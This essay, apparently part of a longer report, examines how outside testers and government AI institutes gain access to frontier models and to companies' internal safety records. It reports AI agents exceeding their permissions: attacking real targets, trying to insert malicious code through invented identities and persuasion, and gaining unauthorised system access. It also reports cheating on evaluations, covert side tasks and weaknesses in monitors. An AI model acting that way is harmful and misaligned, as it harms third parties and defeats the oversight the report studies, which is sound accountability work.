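METR accepts no payment for its tests. According to METR, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they charge by. OpenAI has said it offers outside testers payment or free use of its models, and that no payment depends on the result.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing the companies' money, but it still needs their cooperation to test a model before release. Once a model is public, METR can test it without permission. Three of the 15 reports on its list had no company involvement, and all three were on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download those models and examine their internal workings. That is more access than METR got through OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR gets it only after the models are released.

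## What access do government AI institutes have?

UK AISI and CAISI have no power to make a company hand over a model or a document. Like METR and Apollo Research, they test new models with the companies' agreement. Their governments give them resources that private testers rarely have, such as classified test sites and help from cyber defence agencies. But neither has published evidence that it has read a company's release records. In June 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its tests.

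### Britain's voluntary system

UK AISI is part of a government ministry, and Parliament has never passed a law giving it powers of its own. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's controls on AI. One is the lack of statutory powers to get access to models. Others concern independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before a release, and a "power to stop".

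In July the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system before Parliament but said that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In October the government announced AI security plans that included changes to the law, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. That month it also proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

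On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported his concern that Britain might lose access to these models if it acted alone, because companies build most of them in the United States and China. The government could still want the option of inspecting a company without a duty to test every model.

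Reynolds's worry is reasonable for a country that depends on foreign models. But that dependence also weakens the voluntary system, because a company that would keep its models out of Britain to avoid a compulsory test can also decline a voluntary one. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. The institute needs the companies' goodwill to see their models, which must make it harder for the institute to criticise them.

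### The American order of June 2026

No law establishes CAISI either. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, is also working on a wider draft that would both establish the centre in law and limit many state AI laws.

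The main American rules on testing come from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It told officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on how good the model is at cyberattack. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this can be read as requiring a licence or approval before release.

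The order's thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three would still be taking part. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. METR, a non-profit, had about four weeks with GPT-5 under a private agreement, so the order offers the government roughly what METR had already obtained in a good case.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models the framework covers and helps write the classified test on which that decision rests. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch its mistakes. It proposed that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the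 standard independently. NASA similarly set the conditions for shuttle launches and judged whether it had met them.

The order gave CAISI no role by name. It assigned the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and asked them to consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought this duplicated CAISI's existing work. In August a White House official said the details of the voluntary cyber tests were final, but didn't immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

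### What companies have agreed to provide

In August 2024 the American institute signed its first agreements with AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to test them. The British and American institutes had agreed that April to test models together and share what they learned.

By May 2026 the American centre had renegotiated those agreements and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre's parent institute described what they cover:

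- tests before a model is public, and further tests and research afterwards
- testing in classified environments
- evaluators from other parts of government, who also advise through a group of national security specialists

Companies also often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions can reveal faults that the full safeguards hide, as SecureBio's DNA screening test showed. CAISI is a small office, but NIST said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies still had not released. The public has seen the results of only a few of these evaluations.

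Outsiders also have trouble checking the terms. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with companies, and asked why.

UK AISI has separate partnerships with several AI companies. It described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 as voluntary collaboration. That December it signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it began working with Microsoft on dangerous abilities and safeguards. It announced the Microsoft partnership the same day the American centre announced its own.

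### The joint tests of 2024

The agreements soon led to two joint tests, first of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. The institutes had access to both models before the public did. UK AISI published the Claude results on 19 November 2024, about four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 results on 18 December, about two weeks after release.

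The testers measured how well each model could help with biology, cyberattacks and software development, and they also attacked Claude's safeguards. They called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. METR, a private tester, made a similar complaint about having too little time to test OpenAI's o3 a few months later.

### What the institutes have tested in 2026

UK AISI has published most of this year's results.

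| Model | Tester | When the results came out | What the tester found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | April, six days after Anthropic announced the model | Much better than earlier models at simulated cyberattacks with several steps |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | About the end of April | The second model to finish one of those simulations from beginning to end |
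| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | July, after the public could use it | Weaker at cyberattack than the leading American models |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Shortly after tests on 25–28 July | Some agents attacked real targets without permission |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | 28 September, 25 days after release | More unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models |

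The Mythos Preview test is the best evidence that the voluntary system can work. Anthropic had held the model back because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and that security experts widely cited the findings. Britain had no legal power to demand access, and probably got it because the institute had tested models since 2023 and Anthropic thought its opinion useful.

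In its July tests, UK AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers to measure the most that the agents could do. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. eWEEK described the most serious case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI identified no real harm.

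UK AISI published an incident report. In October it described the security changes it had made, and later that month it examined why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It treated its own failure more openly than NASA treated the foam loss of October 2002. But the incident also gives companies a reason to hesitate before handing over a model without safeguards, and makes it hard for a government tester to argue for more access.

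In September the institute tested in simulations whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar. It found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In OpenAI's own comparison, Astra had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be true, because OpenAI had replayed its employees' ordinary coding tasks, while UK AISI had built situations in which an attack was possible. Still, anyone who had read only OpenAI's figures would have had too favourable a view of Astra, and the public had been using the model for more than three weeks before it could read the institute's result.

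### When access came late

In the best-known dispute over timing, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking promises it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Companies at the summit had promised to be open about their safety tests and about the role of governments and other outsiders in them. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety document on the model, which was short, until weeks later. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

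That answer could be accurate and still not address the complaint, because a company can truthfully say that an institute has checked its model even if the check came after the release, too late to affect the decision to release it. Members of Parliament had no document that would settle the matter, because neither the company nor the institute had to publish when access began.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3, giving UK AISI access before release. A member of Parliament then asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied in January that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By July he had told Parliament that the institute received recent core models early from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not name xAI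 or Meta.

Kimi K3 was also tested late, but before its weights were published. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights, the files that let anyone run the model themselves, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore came too late to influence the first release, but in time to warn people before the weights were out. Khanna quoted its finding that Kimi's safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. A company can't take back weights once it has published them, so this was the last chance for the result to affect their release.

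Access can also come on time but to the wrong version, as with GPT-5.5, whose final safeguards UK AISI couldn't check.

### Money, staff and secrets

The American centre gets $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put this at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million. Even the American centre has almost 14 times as much money as the panel, but it needs more because running models through thousands of tests costs far more than attending reviews.

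American lawmakers disagree about how much funding the centre needs. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed removing a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, and withdrew that too.

Governments' main advantage over private testers is probably their access to classified information. A private biologist can judge whether a model's advice would help a beginner, but someone with a security clearance can also compare it with what the state knows about weapons programmes and foreign hackers. The American agreements allow such tests in classified settings. UK AISI has shared its work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on defending their networks.

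A government can also keep its test questions secret from the companies. CAISI worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, on DualChem, 600 chemistry questions about knowledge with both good and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale withheld the data so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. The government chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 models. The best answered about 67 per cent of the questions correctly. Models often answered a question even after they had identified the knowledge as possibly dangerous.

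A drawback of secrecy is that a company can't easily dispute the result of a classified test, and the public can't tell whether the test was any good.

### Have they read the release records?

UK AISI has had more access inside the companies than a tester who only sends questions to a model. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors, the systems that check for misbehaviour when a company's own staff use its models. It has also spent more time than most on what a good safety case, or written safety argument, should contain. Since 2024 it has published outlines and templates for safety cases, including one for arguing that a model isn't capable of a dangerous cyberattack.

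But its list of published work, which runs from February 2024 to October 2026, contains no review of a company's actual risk assessments, incident logs or release decisions. The American agreements provide for "information-sharing", which NIST didn't define, and the June order mentions access to models but not to documents about them. Staff may well see some records in private. METR received answers to a questionnaire and details of internal incidents from OpenAI, and a government institute could presumably ask for the same. If staff do see such records, the public can't know what they read or whether it changed their conclusions.

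Government AI institutes can run tests that a company hasn't thought of. If a test found a fault, though, they would have trouble learning that the company's staff had already seen it twice and decided to accept it. NASA's panel can't run tests, but it can read NASA's records when NASA cooperates.

### Who appoints them and whom they answer to

| | The panel | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | None of its own | None of its own; a bill is before Congress |
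| Who controls appointments | NASA's Administrator, for six-year terms | The ministry | The administration, which can remove the director at will |
| Who pays | NASA | The British government | Congress, through the Commerce Department |
| Whom it reports to | The Administrator and Congress | Ministers | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |

The panel depends on the agency it reviews for its members and its money. Neither institute depends on AI companies in this way. A company can refuse to give an institute access, but it can't dismiss the institute's staff or cut its budget. The institutes depend instead on governments that want their countries to benefit from AI.

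In April 2026 the U.S. administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since then. Members of NASA's panel have much better protection because they serve six-year terms, though the removals of 2001 showed that this protection isn't complete.

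The White House has also taken closer control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

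Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and a finding can't influence a decision if nobody with power reads it. But CAISI would gain more from a legal duty like the panel's to report to Congress as well as to the executive. When NASA withheld information on commercial crew, the panel could complain to Congress in its own annual report. The people who described the White House arrangement would speak only anonymously, to protect colleagues still at the centre.

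### New names and fewer reports

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It wanted the institute to focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias and freedom of speech. The research changed less than the new name might suggest. The institute has since published work on fraud and cybercrime, but also on flattery by chatbots, political persuasion, and whether models would sabotage safety research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 summarized two years of tests for the public.

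The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government, and the administration told it to study Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. The centre published critical evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and May 2026. In 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

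The order to stop publishing has mattered far more than either name. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials including Cairncross had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new executive order. The centre could still test models and share the results inside government. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let it publish where possible, because other researchers benefited from its findings. In an August letter, Khanna complained that the centre had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda in Chinese models. By November it still wasn't publishing its own reports, according to ABC News.

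Some of CAISI's work has reached the public through partners. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, after the reported order, and Scale published DualChem in October. Neither was CAISI's own pre-release assessment of a new American model, the kind of work that its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and the others were mainly meant to allow.

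## Can outsiders read an AI company's internal safety records?

Some can, but mostly at Anthropic and on terms that the company sets. Since August 2025, the non-profit tester METR has read full versions of Anthropic's risk reports and published reviews of them. This is the closest thing in AI to the NASA panel's access to program records. METR has agreed every time that the danger was low, but by spring 2026 it was basing that judgment largely on evidence from outside the reports.

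### The first review

Anthropic wrote its first risk report in the summer of 2025, about two models already on sale, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. The report covers sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research or tampering with the data used to train its successors. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, arguing that Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and probably had no lasting dangerous goals.

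According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had almost ten weeks with the report, from the draft Anthropic sent on 20 August to the final version on 26 October. Anthropic gave METR the full text and the redacted version, a critical review by an internal team, samples of data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. Anthropic also let METR question its staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research about the early version of Opus 4 that Apollo had tested.

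METR then gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody knew of any reason why the model's reasoning traces would look misleadingly innocent. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR completed only one interview before it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

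Anthropic initially told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. Such pressure is a concern because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A tester who could only use the model would have had little chance of discovering this, and Anthropic might not have looked again if nobody had asked.

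METR had to take other answers on trust. For example, it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. It acknowledged that it had assumed good faith in many places, and that its method wouldn't work if a developer was trying to manipulate the review.

Anthropic also asked METR to assess the redactions publicly. They were fairly small and covered how the company filters its training data, how it trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of some internal research. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse a model. But it asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted material about differences between models, because METR's conclusion depended on it. Anthropic then added a description of what it had shared.

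METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might be following bad motives by something like instinct, without writing them down, and might recognise a test without reasoning about it. METR still considered this unlikely, because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. Anthropic dealt with many of METR's criticisms before the review was published. An earlier draft listed 23 issues, six of them significant, and the published version listed 12, three of them significant. A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to check the review before publication, and Anthropic changed nothing.

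### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

The next review was faster. Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and three weeks later METR submitted its review to Anthropic for clearance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little more about the danger. The passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

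METR learned more from Anthropic's answers to over two dozen questions. For instance, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

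METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and made two major objections. It first objected that Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without studying closely whether the model recognised them. The model had also misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR found 19 runs with cheating when it measured Opus 4.6's time horizon, compared with five for the previous model, although it hadn't checked the two in the same way. It also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

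METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This was a sensible reason for a reviewer in March to feel reassured, but such evidence isn't available when a company first decides whether to release a model.

Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues in a second version of its review. METR also reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model. Anthropic was monitoring 10 per cent of the work done with its coding tool, Claude Code, and METR recommended that it monitor close to all of it.

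The survey came up again in METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger that AI will take over scientific research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was not at this point, or very close to it, because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The company gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished review on 27 April. METR had no marked redactions to judge, because Anthropic had summarised the internal evidence instead of printing it with parts blacked out.

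The survey looked much weaker on closer inspection. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. But the lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, which is a much weaker claim than "very low". The survey's title and opening lines told staff that it would help to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted only the five participants whose first answers were less reassuring, to clarify what they had meant. In its sabotage review, METR had understood that all five then changed their answers, but it later learned that one had never answered the question directly.

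METR found no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it saw only summaries of them, and the one miscounted answer made little difference overall. But the episode is a good argument for letting outsiders read the underlying records. METR could find these faults without testing anything, by comparing what Anthropic had published with the questions its staff were asked and their answers. A reader of NASA's papers on foam loss could have noticed in the same way that its offices disagreed.

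METR also disagreed with the reasoning, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration. AI systems might run all the experiments while people choose only the general direction. METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported that the model was automating an important field. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the survey, so it published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed the correction.

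METR published these reviews on 8 May. Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, but neither Anthropic's report nor METR's review applied to that model.

### The risk report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered more capable models, including Mythos 5. The section on misalignment, the danger that a model has goals or habits its developers didn't intend, is a chain of eight claims. Anthropic held that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment running undetected through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely. It was less sure of its safeguards, which it thought only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such hidden misalignment did exist. The section also includes Claude's own review of the argument.

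METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

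This reassurance depends on the model's limited ability, so it lasts only until a company builds a more capable one. METR's agreement about July is therefore weak evidence about the models that came after.

The redactions mattered more this time. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and after reading them METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report would have thought too highly of that monitoring. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR had found that the removed passages made little difference, but nobody could have known from that what the next report would leave out.

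Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments, and none affected its conclusions. Anthropic responded to doubts about its records mainly by giving access to more of them.

### Working inside Anthropic

Preparing records for METR had already led Anthropic to an incident that its own search had missed. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyberattack tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set it up wrongly. Anthropic had found these incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR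 in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude look closely at 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the missing transcripts when they had to hand over a complete set. Similarly, NASA found two missed foam losses only when the accident board made it look again.

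Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, for much the same reasons that it redacts its risk reports, so it wanted outsiders to read the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had started talks with Hugging Face.

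Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to its internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company can't veto their published conclusions, which removes the most troubling term of the earlier reviews. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive details.

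METR published the first results of this deeper access on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It had read a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

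Most readers will never see that data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, covers how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, say that there were redactions, and list in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure what to make of it.

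| METR's review | What METR could read | Dates | Anthropic's control over the text | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage | Full report, internal review, answers to a checklist; one interview | 20 August to 26 October 2025 | Checked it before publication; changed nothing | Agreed that risk was low |
| Opus 4.6, sabotage | Full report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Could veto or redact; one point reworded | Agreed, but found several steps weak |
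| Opus 4.6, automated research | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, monitoring results | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Could veto or redact; did neither | Agreed, but only because of outside evidence |
| August report, misalignment | Internal version of the report | Published 20 October 2026 | Could veto or redact; did neither | Agreed as a best guess, because abilities were limited |
| August report, automated research | Private version and extensive internal data | Published 5 November 2026 | Could redact | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed |

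As METR gained deeper access, the public could check less of its work. In 2025 Anthropic removed a few details from a report whose evidence was mostly public. In November 2026 readers had to trust METR's judgement on evidence they couldn't see. This is better for outsiders than trusting Anthropic alone, but only to the extent that METR is competent and independent.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

None of the other leading companies appears to have let an outsider publish a comparable review of its risk report. The closest equivalent is a pilot that METR ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026 to assess the danger from AI systems that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four together, and the companies had no right to approve it before publication. METR considered this a meaningful improvement, since some of its earlier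 agreements had required it to submit reports for approval. But it warned that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It wants the whole industry to adopt regular outside assessments of this kind.

METR has also tested the monitoring system that helps produce OpenAI's internal records. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported in October that a pilot stress test had uncovered several new vulnerabilities. The finding was useful to anyone relying on OpenAI's own incident figures, such as its count of how often GPT-6 Astra misbehaved on employees' coding tasks, because a flawed monitor will undercount incidents.

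### Proposals for fuller audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and others, proposes a more formal system. Outside auditors would verify AI companies' claims about safety and security, and compare the companies' systems and practices with relevant standards. They would need secure access to a great deal of private information. The paper argues that publication alone isn't enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential and the public often needs an expert to interpret the rest.

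They also proposed a scale, so that people can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 is an audit of a particular system within a limited time, with restricted access. It resembles the best outside testing that companies already allow.
- Levels 2 and 3 give auditors a broader view of the company and require them to take less of what it tells them on trust.
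- Level 4 is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Governments could rely on it to enforce a treaty.

The proposal is for every frontier developer to start at level 1, and for the most advanced companies to aim for level 2 soon. A scale like this would help readers of METR's reviews, because a headline about an independent reviewer agreeing with Anthropic would look the same at any level. By METR's own account, its first review couldn't have withstood deliberate deception, so it was far below level 4.

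Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Auditors need definite claims to check, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on behavioural tests, but training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks people can't develop proper standards while they have to depend on private judgements, so she wants the evidence to be public.

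METR's reviews partly support her. Its researchers and Anthropic's couldn't agree with confidence on what some of the hidden evidence meant. More auditors with the same confidential access might not do any better, but hundreds of outside researchers might if they could see the evidence. An outsider can still check some facts before the science is settled, such as whether 15 or 16 people answered a question and whether a company searched all of its transcripts.

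Other critics object to the choice of reviewer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

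The point about authority seems to me the strongest objection to Amodei's comparison, since a bank can't make its supervisor leave. Social ties are harder to weigh.

METR has criticised Anthropic in public several times, and few people outside the companies have the expertise to replace it. But a company choosing among friendly experts could easily pick the least troublesome. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

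### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has the most detailed rules on outside evaluators. Companies sign it voluntarily, as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its provisions on outside evaluation work as follows:

- **Who evaluates.** A company must have qualified independent evaluators test a model that could cause large-scale harm, in addition to its own tests. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.
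- **Who chooses them.** The company does.
- **What they see.** Evaluation teams should get suitable access to the model and information about it, such as its specifications and earlier test results.
- **How long they have.** The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most dangers and methods. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra.
- **Who reads the result.** The company includes the evaluators' reports in the file it sends to the EU's AI Office.

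These evaluators test models, and the code doesn't entitle them to read a company's incident logs or the notes of its release decisions. The AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand documents from a company and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but doesn't require an audit. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against them. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting that it had used very few. If it hires evaluators, it chooses them and decides what they may read.

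SB 53 does more to preserve records and get them to the state. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, so an engineer can raise a concern even if no outside reviewer asks about it.

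New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It doesn't require them to hire an auditor either, so it gives no outside reviewer a right to see their files.

Illinois has gone further than both. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law with such a requirement. An annual audit can't cover each release, because companies now bring out several models a year, but it could check whether a company followed its own procedures over many releases. How well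 it does this will depend largely on which internal records the auditors can insist on reading. If developers hire and pay the auditors, as listed companies do with their accountants, an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the next year's work.

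## Would more access, more time or more authority have helped most?

Before the loss of Columbia, NASA's advisers would probably have gained most from more authority, especially the power to decide what counted as a problem. NASA already had records of the foam loss, and the advisers had had almost twenty years to notice them. Most outsiders who examine AI models can't read the companies' release records, so they would probably gain most from access. More time would help them less, because a tester with a fast connection can run a model thousands of times in a few days.

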